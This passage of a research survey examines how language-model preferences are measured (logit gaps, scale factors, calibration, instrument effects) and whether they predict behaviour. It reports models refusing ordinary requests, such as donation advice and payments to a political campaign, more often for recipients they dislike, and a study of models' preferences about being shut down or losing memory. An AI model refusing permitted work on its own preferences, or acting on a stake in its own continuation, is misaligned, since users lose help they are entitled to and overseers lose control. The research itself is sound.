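Sampling error or the exact wording may also account for some of the median shift. Trhlik and colleagues checked this for a second set of choices, in which the models compared countries on traits such as democracy and "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 (70B), a change of setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, a paraphrase in 3 of 30 and a change of temperature in 8 of 150. They didn't run these checks on the exchange rates. In the portfolio study, rewording the prompt changed Ministral 3's estimated risk aversion by a factor of 2.7.

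It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed or only the task did. In the Reddit setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more favourable to being in debt and to a housing crash, perhaps because it was choosing what would make a livelier post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the shifts come from the model's own preferences or from its guesses about what the user expects. Either way, a rate measured with a bare question may not apply when the model is writing something for a user.

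### Asking in a different way

A researcher can also keep the setting fixed and change the method of measurement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations or doing repetitive work. Hung used five instruments, meaning five kinds of prompt:

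- a forced choice between two outcomes;
- a prediction by the model of which outcome it would choose;
- a game in which the model collects points until a numerically graded cost makes it stop;
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words;
- a direct request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another.

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in a set of measurements among its possible sources. Suppose one model minds shutdown more than memory loss, and another model minds memory loss more. If all five instruments show this difference, it counts as a difference between the models. If it appears in forced choices but disappears or reverses in the games, it counts as an interaction of model, instrument and outcome. The results were:

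| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Outcomes differ in the same way for every model and instrument | 17.9% |
| Instruments rate the outcomes differently, in the same way for every model | 29.7% |
| Models rate the outcomes differently, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Models rate the outcomes differently, depending on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Answers differ when the same prompt is repeated | 31.1% |

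The third and fourth rows contain everything that distinguishes one model from another, and the fourth accounts for 87.6% of their sum. Noisy estimates could produce some of that share, so to find out how much, Hung simulated studies in which all the instruments measured the same underlying values. The fourth row's share averaged 28% in these simulations and exceeded 36.5% in only one in twenty.

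Before the analysis, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any difference in scale factor, so the study can't show whether one model has larger gaps than another. The instruments still differ in the order and spacing they give the outcomes, and differences in scale can't be the reason.

Similar instruments mostly agreed. Averaged over the models, scores from forced choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and scores from the numerical and verbal games correlated at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that the negative figure could come from a wording error in the verbal game. The headline figure stays at 81% or more when any one instrument is removed.

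This was a small project by an independent researcher, who collected all the answers in 102 minutes during a research sprint in August 2026. The analysis needs a score in every cell, so Hung dropped three of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused many questions and its usable exchange rates were all exactly zero, Hermes often ran past the length limit, and Llama also had missing scores. The five remaining models largely agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there was little difference between them to measure. The 87.6% might be lower for outcomes on which models really disagree. For human oversight, only 24% of the differences between models depended on the instrument.

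Repeating a prompt doesn't solve this problem. Hung estimates that one instrument, used once, would reproduce about 5% of the variation in a model's profile over the 15 outcomes. Five instruments with five repetitions each would reproduce 35%, and ten repetitions each would raise this only to 38%. Reaching 80% would take about 38 instruments.

### Before or after the model reasons

Researchers also have to choose whether to read the gap before or after the model reasons. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) turns reasoning off for every model and reads the probabilities of the two labels directly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two prompts, one that asks for only "A" or "B" and one that tells the model to reason first. Reasoning can't always be turned off. Hung left it on for every model, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected requests that turned it off.

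Logit gaps taken before and after a model reasons measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this distinction for confidence in factual and mathematical answers. Before reasoning, a model's confidence estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and afterwards it estimates whether the answer it reached is correct. Similarly, a gap before reasoning shows which option the model favours on reading the prompt, while a gap afterwards shows which option it favours given everything it has written.

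If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may already have settled the answer by the time the logits are measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen3-VL (8B), a model that handles images and text, reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but from the second round on the log-probabilities were close to zero, which means the model gave its answer a probability of nearly 1. The paper argues that a single chain of reasoning has the same effect to a lesser degree, even if it never states the answer outright. If a model writes three paragraphs in favour of the park and then gives "park" a probability of 0.9999, the logit gap of 9.2 mostly shows that the answer agrees with those paragraphs.

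Averaging the probabilities over many runs fixes this, because the average matches how often the model picks each answer. Averaging the gaps is less useful, because that average would grow if the model gave its final token a higher probability in each run, even if it still picked A in 70% of runs.

Reasoning can also change the tradeoffs. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility experiment on Qwen 3 without reasoning, the median shift in exchange rates between settings fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36. On the country questions, however, Llama 3.3 (70B) showed significant differences between settings in 41 of 60 tests without reasoning and 22 with it. Its answers were more consistent without reasoning, which made differences easier to detect. Context effects therefore occur in both modes, and it is safest to measure a model in the mode people will use.

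### The scale problem

Comparing models raises a difficulty that economists and sociologists met long ago in comparing groups of people. Imagine commuters in two towns who choose between a bus and a train. A researcher fits a logit model to each town and gets these coefficients:

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more minute | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Effect of one more dollar | −0.40 | −0.20 |
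| Value of an hour saved | $15 | $15 |
| Chance of taking a train that is 10 minutes faster at the same price | 73% | 62% |

Commuters in the two towns may care equally about time and money, even though both coefficients are twice as large in Town 1. The data from Town 2 may be missing more of what affects the choice, such as the weather or where people's friends sit. A logit model treats these influences as noise and scales its coefficients so that the noise has size 1 in both towns, so more noise makes every coefficient smaller.

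In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this. The researcher looks for a single number by which all of one group's coefficients can be multiplied to match the other group's. If differences remain that chance can't explain, the groups have different tastes. Otherwise, noise alone could explain the original difference. Here the number is 2. The test can't show whether people in Town 2 choose more noisily or care half as much about everything.

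Paul Allison showed in 1999 that the same problem affects comparisons between men and women. In data on biochemists, publishing another article seemed to raise men's chances of promotion more than women's. But that difference could also arise if unmeasured influences on promotion varied more among the women. His correction requires at least one factor to have the same effect in both groups.

Even when language models are sampled at the same temperature, their logit gaps are hard to compare because the scale factor κ can differ between models, as the noise does between towns.

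### How training changes sharpness

There is good evidence that training changes how sharply a model's probabilities favour one answer. Much of it comes from factual questions, where researchers can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models with only pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when they make the answers more accurate.

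*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect training on the next-token loss to produce calibration, as long as the model can tell from the question how likely it is to give each answer. The theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Suppose a model gives its preferred answers to a set of two-option questions a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. After further training, it gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.95 and is right 72% of the time. Its log-odds have risen from 0.85 to 2.9, but its accuracy has barely improved. If the same training also pushed its probabilities for choices between holidays toward 0 and 1, the logit gaps for those choices could more than triple without any change in what the model would give up for a better hotel.

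Dividing all the gaps by one scale factor would undo a uniform change of this kind, but *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) suggests that the change isn't uniform. It reports that reinforcement learning steadily concentrated the probabilities for the answer's first token. When the researchers split the training data by reward and trained on each part, the model became much more certain with the high-reward part. The scale factor may therefore depend on how closely a prompt resembles those that earned high rewards in training, which would make gaps hard to compare across prompts even within a single model.

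### Do preferences grow stronger with capability?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Revealed Preferences* that more capable models have stronger preferences. They gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two questions from Quora, or between two work tasks from the GDPval benchmark. Each model stated its choice on the first line and then had to answer the question or begin the task it had chosen.

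They fitted a score to every question and task with the Bradley–Terry model, corrected for position, and calculated the probability of each choice from these scores. Their measure of strength is the average distance of these probabilities from one half:

strength = average of |P(A over B) − 0.5|

Strength rose with a general index of capability, with a correlation of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. It also rose with each of six other capability measures, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of index.

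The strength does depend on scale, though. Suppose a model has gaps of 0.5 and 1 on two pairs of questions. Its probabilities are 0.62 and 0.73, and its strength is 0.18. If both gaps double, the strength rises to 0.31, although every exchange rate stays the same. A higher strength could therefore mean that capable models value the differences between tasks more, or only that they have a larger scale factor. Wang and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 1, which doesn't separate these explanations.

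Reasoning is another confound. The nine models that always reasoned have an average capability score of 40, compared with 26 for the nine that didn't. In the portfolio study's small check, all four models had a larger scale factor when they reasoned before choosing. Wang and colleagues also had no pretrained versions of their models to compare, so they couldn't tell how much of the pattern came from later training.

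The fit also ties strength to consistency. Each model compared the Quora questions in groups of ten. If its choices within a group form a perfect ranking, larger gaps always improve the Bradley–Terry model's fit, so the gaps would grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty on large scores, which therefore helps determine the size of the gaps for very consistent models. They found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles, so part of the rise in strength may reflect this greater consistency.

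Their experiment on tedious work partly tests whether the scale factor fully explains the differences between models. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of one task, such as sorting words (tedious) or inventing metaphors (creative). Among models that always reasoned, the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative tasks more often. A larger scale factor would produce this pattern if the models already had those preferences, since it pushes every probability further from one half. Among models that didn't reason, capability mainly affected choices about tedious tasks. A uniform increase in scale wouldn't produce that, unless those models were nearly indifferent about the length of creative tasks. But this comparison rests on nine models, and the trend among them isn't statistically significant.

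A cleaner test would be to train one model in several ways and compare the resulting versions' choices. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses this design to study confidence. It trains three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of problems: one on worked examples, one with reinforcement learning and one to imitate a larger model. If versions trained this way differed on Wang and colleagues' measure but had the same exchange rates between tasks, they would differ in strength only by scale.

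### Ways to put gaps on a common scale

The most cautious remedy is to compare only ranks. Wang and colleagues found that the median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of work, so the models agreed more about which questions they favour than about which work. Changes of scale don't affect these correlations, but the correlations also don't measure whether one model has stronger preferences than another. Comparing ranks also requires a stable order, which is doubtful for outcomes that lie close together.

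Exchange rates keep some information about the size of a preference. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a separate logit model to each language model's choices and uses the coefficients to calculate what that language model would pay for a feature. As with the commuters, the scale factor cancels. If one language model would pay $40 for a view and another $20, the first values the view twice as much relative to money. The rates don't show whether it values views more or money less. The calculation assumes that differences in value determine the odds of each choice and that each dollar counts equally.

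A researcher can say that the first model cares more about views only if she has an anchor, a good that she assumes matters equally to both models. Allison's correction relies on the same kind of assumption. The anchor has to be a difference between two outcomes, such as "no change" and receiving $1 million, because fixing one outcome at zero sets the scale's starting point but not its unit. Trhlik and colleagues divided utilities by the utility of large sums of money, but the exchange rate between money and a human life still differed between settings by a median factor of 1.89. The choices don't show whether the value of a life changed or the value of the money did.

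Using several anchors helps, because a researcher can at least check whether the gaps between them keep the same proportions. But the best candidates for anchors are hard to measure. Trhlik and colleagues found that world events had the most stable ranks, with nuclear war near the bottom everywhere, but such one-sided choices give little evidence about the size of the gaps.

The last remedy is to estimate each model's sharpness and divide it out. One could find the temperature that calibrates a model on factual questions and apply the same temperature to its preferences. This assumes that training sharpened both kinds of answer equally, which is doubtful because reinforcement learning has uneven effects. One could also estimate sharpness from the preferences, as Helzner does, but this works only within a study that fixes the scale of value.

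Even there, comparisons can be difficult. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about urns, varying the sampling temperature to see whether the estimated sensitivity would change. The data supported an effect in only two of the four combinations of model and task.

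## Does a large gap mean the model cares, or only that it is confident?

Even if researchers could put every model's gaps on a common scale, a gap of 3 would still fit both "I am sure A is better" and "A is much better." The first statement is about how strong the evidence is and the second is about how much the choice matters, so either can be true without the other.

How confident someone is that one option is better can differ from how much better it is. A driver who passes two petrol stations selling the same fuel can be 99.9% sure that the one charging a cent less per litre is the better choice, but it saves her only 50 cents on a 50-litre tank. She is in the same position as the traveller who can have an extra dollar with her trip to Paris. A patient has to choose between two operations, one of which would give him ten more years of life than the other. The evidence makes it 60% likely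 that the first operation is the better one, so choosing it gains him two years on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2). If log-odds followed confidence, they would be 6.9 for the driver and 0.4 for the patient, but if they followed the importance of the difference, the patient's would be far larger than the driver's.

### Checking confidence against an answer key

Factual questions have right answers, so a researcher can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. Calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) point out in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* that a model that gets half its answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a probability of 50%, but those probabilities don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

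Pretraining tends to produce calibration because a miscalibrated model can easily reduce its loss. For example, if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right only 60% of the time, it can lower that probability to 60%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that pretraining should find such improvements. In more than 650 tests, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that DPO contributes to the problem. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

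The conversation format can also change a model's confidence when the answer stays the same. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own rather than the user's. For these models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence they express in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

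Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses differences in a model's own token probabilities as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. But anyone reading a post-trained model's gap as confidence should first test that model's calibration.

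### Value questions have no answer key

If a model gives the park a probability of 0.8 and the library 0.2, a researcher can't check whether parks turn out better in 80% of such cases. She could instead compare the gap with how many people choose each option, how much better people judge one option to be, or what a chooser gives up to get the preferred option.

Shares of human choices are the easiest data to collect, but they don't even separate disagreement from doubt. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how viewers feel about Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Half of them might feel content and half sad, or every viewer might be torn between the two feelings. In both cases, a model that matches the shares has a logit gap of zero between the two answers.

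The training reward also determines whether a model learns these shares. A model rewarded for matching one person's answer does best by always giving the most common answer, while a model trained with a logarithmic score, like the pretraining loss, does best by matching the shares. Li and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 (4B) on opinion questions, using a measure of divergence that is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution as people's. The divergence was 0.060 before training, 0.036 after supervised fine-tuning on people's choices, and 0.182 after GRPO with an exact-match reward. Their method, which has the model list the beliefs people hold, how common each is and how its holders would answer, reduced it to 0.020. A lower divergence makes the probabilities a better guide to how many people would choose each option, but not to how much anyone would mind getting the other one.

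Few datasets have enough raters per question to estimate well what share of people prefer each of two answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains models to predict this share, used ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, so a model calibrated to them agrees with Gemini, not necessarily with people.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much better one option is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes methods where raters move a slider, pick a label for the strength of their preference, or sort items into tiers and state how far apart the tiers are. In another method, raters say which of two comparisons is easier to judge. They would pick the driver's choice of petrol station over the patient's choice of operation, so their answers measure ease more than importance. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), raters instead say which of two preferences is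 stronger, which is the kind of comparison between changes that Pareto and Lange discussed.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether raters agree more when they report stronger preferences. It uses HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which several people compare the same two answers and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. The test leaves out one rater and checks whether that person prefers the same answer as the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher when the others' ratings indicated a strong preference than when they indicated a weak one. If agreement rose from 80% to 83.65%, for instance, the log-odds would rise only from 1.39 to 1.63. Judged strength therefore carries some information about reliability, but a model whose gaps exactly matched rater agreement might still reflect judged strength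 only weakly. The test also can't show whether the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal, or whether raters agree more because the difference between the answers is larger or because their judgments are less noisy. As *MixDPO* (2026) points out, training methods usually ignore this second ambiguity by applying the same sensitivity to every reward difference.

To test logit gaps directly, researchers could take pairs of answers on which nearly all raters agree, such as the spelling error and the dangerous health advice, and check whether the gap is larger where raters see a larger improvement. Even if it is, the two scales may differ. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models an AI judge's hidden score as the human score multiplied by a constant, plus a bias that depends on features of the answers. Researchers have to estimate the constant and the bias from human ratings before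 they can convert one scale into the other.

How much someone would give up for an option comes closer to measuring how much it matters to them. The patient might sensibly give up a year of life to get the first operation, even though he is only 60% sure it is better. The driver wouldn't go ten kilometres out of her way to save 50 cents, however sure she is of the price.

### The gap as a readout of evidence

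Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a test from neuroscience to find out what the logit gap represents when there is a right answer. In three simple visual tasks, a version of Qwen 2.5 (7B) that handles images had to decide which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. They varied the strength of the evidence by changing how much the patches or circles differed, or how rounded the shape was.

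The test compares the model with an ideal observer, who sees only a noisy version of the true difference Δ:

d = Δ + ε

Here ε is the noise. The sign of d determines the observer's answer, and the further d is from zero, the more likely the answer is to be right. In people and animals, the same picture produces slightly different impressions each time. A language model computes the same logits from the same picture, so Kumaran and colleagues varied details of the picture that didn't matter to the question, such as the grain of its noise and the exact position of the circles.

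If the logit gap behaves like d, it should have four signatures:

- *Choices follow the evidence.* The more the picture favours an answer, the more often the model gives it.
- *The gap follows the evidence.* The more the picture favours an answer, the further the average gap moves towards it.
- *Larger gaps are more often right at equal difficulty.* Among pictures with the same true difference, the model is right more often when the gap is larger.
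- *The folded X.* As the evidence gets stronger, the gap grows when the model is right and shrinks when it is wrong.

The last signature is the strictest, because a signal that simply grew with the visible difference would rise for right and wrong answers alike. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference is 0.5, the observer is wrong 31% of the time, and d is on average 1.0 from zero when she is right and 0.6 when she is wrong. If the true difference is 2, she is wrong only 2% of the time, and the average distance is 2.1 when she is right and 0.4 when she is wrong. She gets an easy picture wrong only when the noise outweighs strong evidence, and it usually does so only narrowly.

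Qwen's gaps had all four signatures in all three tasks. They also had them in a fourth task without pictures, in which the model chose the larger of two cities. The table shows the folded X in the three tasks for which Kumaran and colleagues report both slopes:

| Task | Increase in evidence | Change in gap when right | Change in gap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.1 more difference in contrast | +0.81 | −0.11 |
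| Circle size | Larger circle's relative radius grows by 7% | +0.72 | −0.37 |
| City population | Ratio of populations doubles | +0.30 | −0.15 |

In the contrast task, the slopes were +8.08 and −1.11 logits per unit of contrast. The gap also predicted correctness better than the picture's objective difficulty did. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the larger difference in contrast 86% of the time and the larger gap 91% of the time.

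The results were similar for Gemma 3 (12B), Gemma 4 (12B) and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3, though in the contrast task Gemma 3's gap stayed flat instead of shrinking when the model was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's results on circle size, where it did little better than chance. To get a usable gap from Gemini, they cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer before the gap became extreme.

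To convert the raw gap into a probability of being right, Kumaran and colleagues divided it by a temperature fitted to some of the trials, then checked the result on 2,000 others in each task. A gap of 3 means 95% confidence if the fitted temperature is 1, but 82% if it is 2. The four signatures don't help determine the temperature, since an ideal observer who reported the cube of d would show them too. They are evidence that larger gaps go with stronger evidence, but not that doubling the gap means the evidence is twice as strong.

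Qwen's use of its own confidence shows the same limit. Kumaran and colleagues told it to withhold an answer about contrast unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 88% of its answers, mostly those with smaller gaps, and 99.95% of the answers it gave were right. But 91% of the withheld answers were right too, so the model ranked its answers well by reliability but set its threshold for answering much too high.

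The evidence is weaker for complex scenes. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini computer-generated pictures of objects, blurred to different degrees, and asked whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a certain object was present. Larger gaps still predicted right answers at a given level of blur. But when the models were wrong, the gap stayed roughly flat or grew as the picture became clearer, rather than shrinking as it does in the folded X. The gap may still track the evidence, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. Without a model of how the evidence leads to a choice, nobody can say whether the folded X should appear.

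### From evidence to value

Getting one pair of noise patches right matters no more than getting another right, so differences in importance can't explain why some gaps were larger. The experiments therefore support reading gaps as graded evidence in simple tasks with right answers. They don't show what a gap means when a model chooses between options with no right answer, such as a park and a library.

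The same framework could apply to value. The gap might reflect a noisy estimate of how much better the park is, divided by the size of the noise, as in the moderate utility model. Or the language model might treat the question as a factual one about which answer people expect, in which case the gap would show how sure it is about what people expect.

An experiment could separate confidence from value by varying the stakes and the evidence independently. In one prompt, complete records might show that programme A prevents one more death than programme B. In another, A might prevent 100 more on average, according to studies with conflicting results about which programme is better. The gap should be larger in the first prompt if it measures confidence and in the second if it measures value. Multiplying all the numbers of deaths by ten, with evidence of the same quality, should change the gap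 only if it measures value.

Even a utility scale that fits many choices well can't show whether a model cares or is only confident, because the same method can produce a scale of preference or of confidence, depending on the question asked. Shrivastava and colleagues gave five models pairs of questions they had already answered, and asked which answer they were more confident was correct. The researchers then fitted scores to these choices with methods that included the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues used to measure preferences between tasks. The scores generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence levels the models stated directly.

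### Consistent choices with nothing at stake

Models also choose consistently between options that make no difference to anyone. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two numbers between 0 and 999 they preferred, and asked the same about pairs of common first names and pairs of invented cities. They presented each pair in both orders and in 50 wordings.

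The larger number won 70% to 79% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the low end and Claude Haiku 4.5 at the high end. Names that begin with a vowel beat other names 60% to 76% of the time. Among the invented cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured names from the computer game The Sims 4 and disfavoured names based on chess, such as Rook's End.

Blumer and colleagues counted choices and did not read logits, but a model that picks the larger number 79% of the time on average must have log-odds of 1.3 or more for some pairs and wordings. If log-odds measured how much a model cares, the model would care more about choosing between two bare numbers than about any choice between investments with a smaller gap. Labels alone can also produce large gaps, as the tests with two identical portfolios showed.

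The options may have some meaning for people, which could explain which one a model favours, but that doesn't make the choice important. Larger numbers are better in test scores and bank balances, and people have favourite numbers. The models also favoured first names that were popular among babies born in 2020, so they may have picked up real human tastes.

Consistency doesn't show that a choice matters either. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues estimated the share of choices they would have to reverse to make them all fit a single ranking. Using the majority choice across the 50 wordings, the share was 7% for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. For numbers, individual wordings ranged from about a third to 0.2%. The wording with the lowest share asked which number the model "would put first". The model apparently treated this as a request to sort the numbers, so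 its most consistent choices probably revealed the least about its preferences.

### What a model states and what it chooses

Asking the model how likely it is to choose each option may not avoid these problems, because the probabilities it states can differ from how often it chooses each one. Sun and Zhang tried this with GPT-4o and the two brands of diapers. They kept the price of Huggies at 30 cents and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents. When the model had to choose, it almost always took Pampers below 30 cents, and about half the time at 34 cents. But its stated probability of choosing Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price.

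In log-odds, the model's stated probabilities vary by less than 0.3 over the whole price range. Its choices imply that the log-odds fall by 0.46 for each extra cent, or 4.6 for a rise of ten cents. Unlike a statement about how good Pampers are, a stated probability of choosing them can be checked against how often the model chooses them, and here the stated probabilities were badly wrong.

Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to state their choice probabilities, much as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are. The model may also have taken the request as a question about shoppers in general. Either way, the stated numbers can't replace the ones in the logits. This doesn't contradict the evidence that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their answer probabilities. That evidence concerns the chance that an answer is correct, while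 Sun and Zhang asked about the chance that the model would give it.

The probabilities behind the choices also depend on how the model has to answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4o could phrase its reply freely and usually wrote a few words such as "I would choose" before naming a brand. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, its choices switched more sharply from one brand to the other as the price rose.

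## Do stronger measured preferences predict what a model will do or give up?

If a number measures how strongly a model prefers one option to another, it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. A model with a stronger preference should give up more to get the option it prefers, work harder for it, or hold to its choice more firmly.

A test of whether measured preferences predict what a model will give up can check only their order, or their relative sizes too. Suppose a model has utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for funding three charities, and a game lets it give up points to send the money to the first or second charity instead of the third. If it gives up more points for the first than for the second, the utilities have the right order. If each point is worth the same to the model, their relative sizes are right only if it gives up 1.5 times as many points for the first, such as 30 for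 the first and 20 for the second. A model that gave up 30 and 29 would pass only the test of order. Both tests require measuring the preference and the sacrifice separately.

How hard someone works for an outcome is a weaker test of how strongly they prefer it than what they would give up for it. A translator who always does her best may care a great deal which charity receives her fee and still translate equally well for either. But if she wouldn't pay a cent to switch the fee from one charity to the other, it would be hard to believe that she strongly preferred one of them.

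### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, then used the same outcomes as incentives. In each prompt, they told a model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. For each comparison, a model wrote one text when the promised outcome was in the top third of its own ranking and another when it was in the bottom third. In the religion category, for example, saving 1,000 people ranked near the top and saving one person near the bottom.

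Three other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. They saw each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. The table shows how often the first text won when there was no tie. It also includes three comparisons that Zhou and Ackerman ran to check whether the quality of the writing could change at all.

| First text against second text | First text won | 95% interval |
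|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The utilities failed the test of ranking in the first row. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, whereas telling the models to try harder produced a reliable advantage in 25 of them. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

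Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the preferred side won more often when the gap in utility was larger. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, and the win rate rose by an estimated 0.7 percentage points per unit, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.2. At the top of that interval, the win rate would be about 12 points higher for the largest gap than for the smallest, so the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

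The spacing of the utilities may also be unreliable. Zhou and Ackerman collected the original choices at temperature 0, so most pairs gave either a clear win or an even split, with little evidence of how strongly the model preferred one option to the other. This could hide a real link between the strength of a preference and the model's behavior, but it can't explain why 1,000 lives worked no better as an incentive than one.

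### Could the writing already be at its best?

The models could have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred, so the incentive's lack of effect isn't explained by models always writing as well as they can. Zhou and Ackerman compared these texts with the ordinary texts that had lost easily to texts written under the effort instruction. The texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time.

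The ordinary prompt in that comparison already promised money for a children's hospital, which the models may also have valued. But preferred outcomes did no better when compared with a competition that offered no prize, and their win rate didn't rise reliably with their utility.

A version of the objection still holds, because the instruction to try harder may have changed how the models interpreted the task. Incident reports written with that instruction were about 66 words longer and used more rare words, and the judges tended to favour longer reports. A model could therefore have already been writing the best plain report it could, until the instruction led it to write a more elaborate one. The promise of a donation doesn't imply that a different kind of report is needed, so a model trained to serve every user well might respond to it as the translator does.

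Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities don't identify desires that motivate models the way comparable preferences might motivate animals. The evidence supports this for writing quality, but it doesn't show that the models would give up nothing for a preferred outcome, because writing a better essay didn't require them to give up anything they had shown signs of valuing.

### Trying again after an error

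Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) measured persistence instead of quality and found some connection with preference. They told models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. In separate prompts, the models rated from 0 to 100 how much they would like each recipient to receive a donation.

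The average number of attempts correlated with the ratings at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With at most 17 recipients, the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance, and even the highest leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that liking and persistence rise together, but doesn't show that persistence rises in proportion to liking.

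Caution about some recipients might explain part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 refused 47 of 50 requests to send money to the Trump campaign. Betley and colleagues left refusals out of the count, but the same caution may also make a model give up sooner on payments it doesn't refuse.

The number of attempts is also on a different scale for each model. When Gemini could pick the recipient itself, 68% of its runs were still going at the limit of 300 turns, after about 149 attempts. In a run that Betley and colleagues present as typical of Claude Opus 4.8, the model tried three times and then asked the user what to do. Gemini may have made more attempts only because it is slower to give up on any task.

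A model's preferences may affect how long it keeps trying more than how well it writes, because an agent facing repeated errors has no clear standard for when to stop. An essay question at least suggests what a good essay would be.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models, which they don't name, which of two donation recipients they preferred, using pairs drawn from 72 recipients. They turned each model's answers into Elo scores, where the difference between two recipients' scores predicts how often the model prefers one to the other. They then looked for the same preferences in other tasks.

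The clearest results came from asking the models for advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, scores based on the models' recommendations had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference scores. This is an easy test of ranking because the two questions are so similar. The user also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences.

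Slama and colleagues also asked the models to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients. The amounts had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the preference scores. The dollar amounts could have been used to test the magnitudes of the scores, but a rank correlation uses only the order of the amounts.

Models often declined to recommend a donation. Slama and colleagues repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. All five models refused more often when a request involved recipients they liked less, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. In a further analysis that used the sizes of the preference scores, the number of refusals rose especially steeply when a model disliked both recipients. This suggests that the sizes carry some information, although the analysis doesn't show that they predict refusals better than ranks would.

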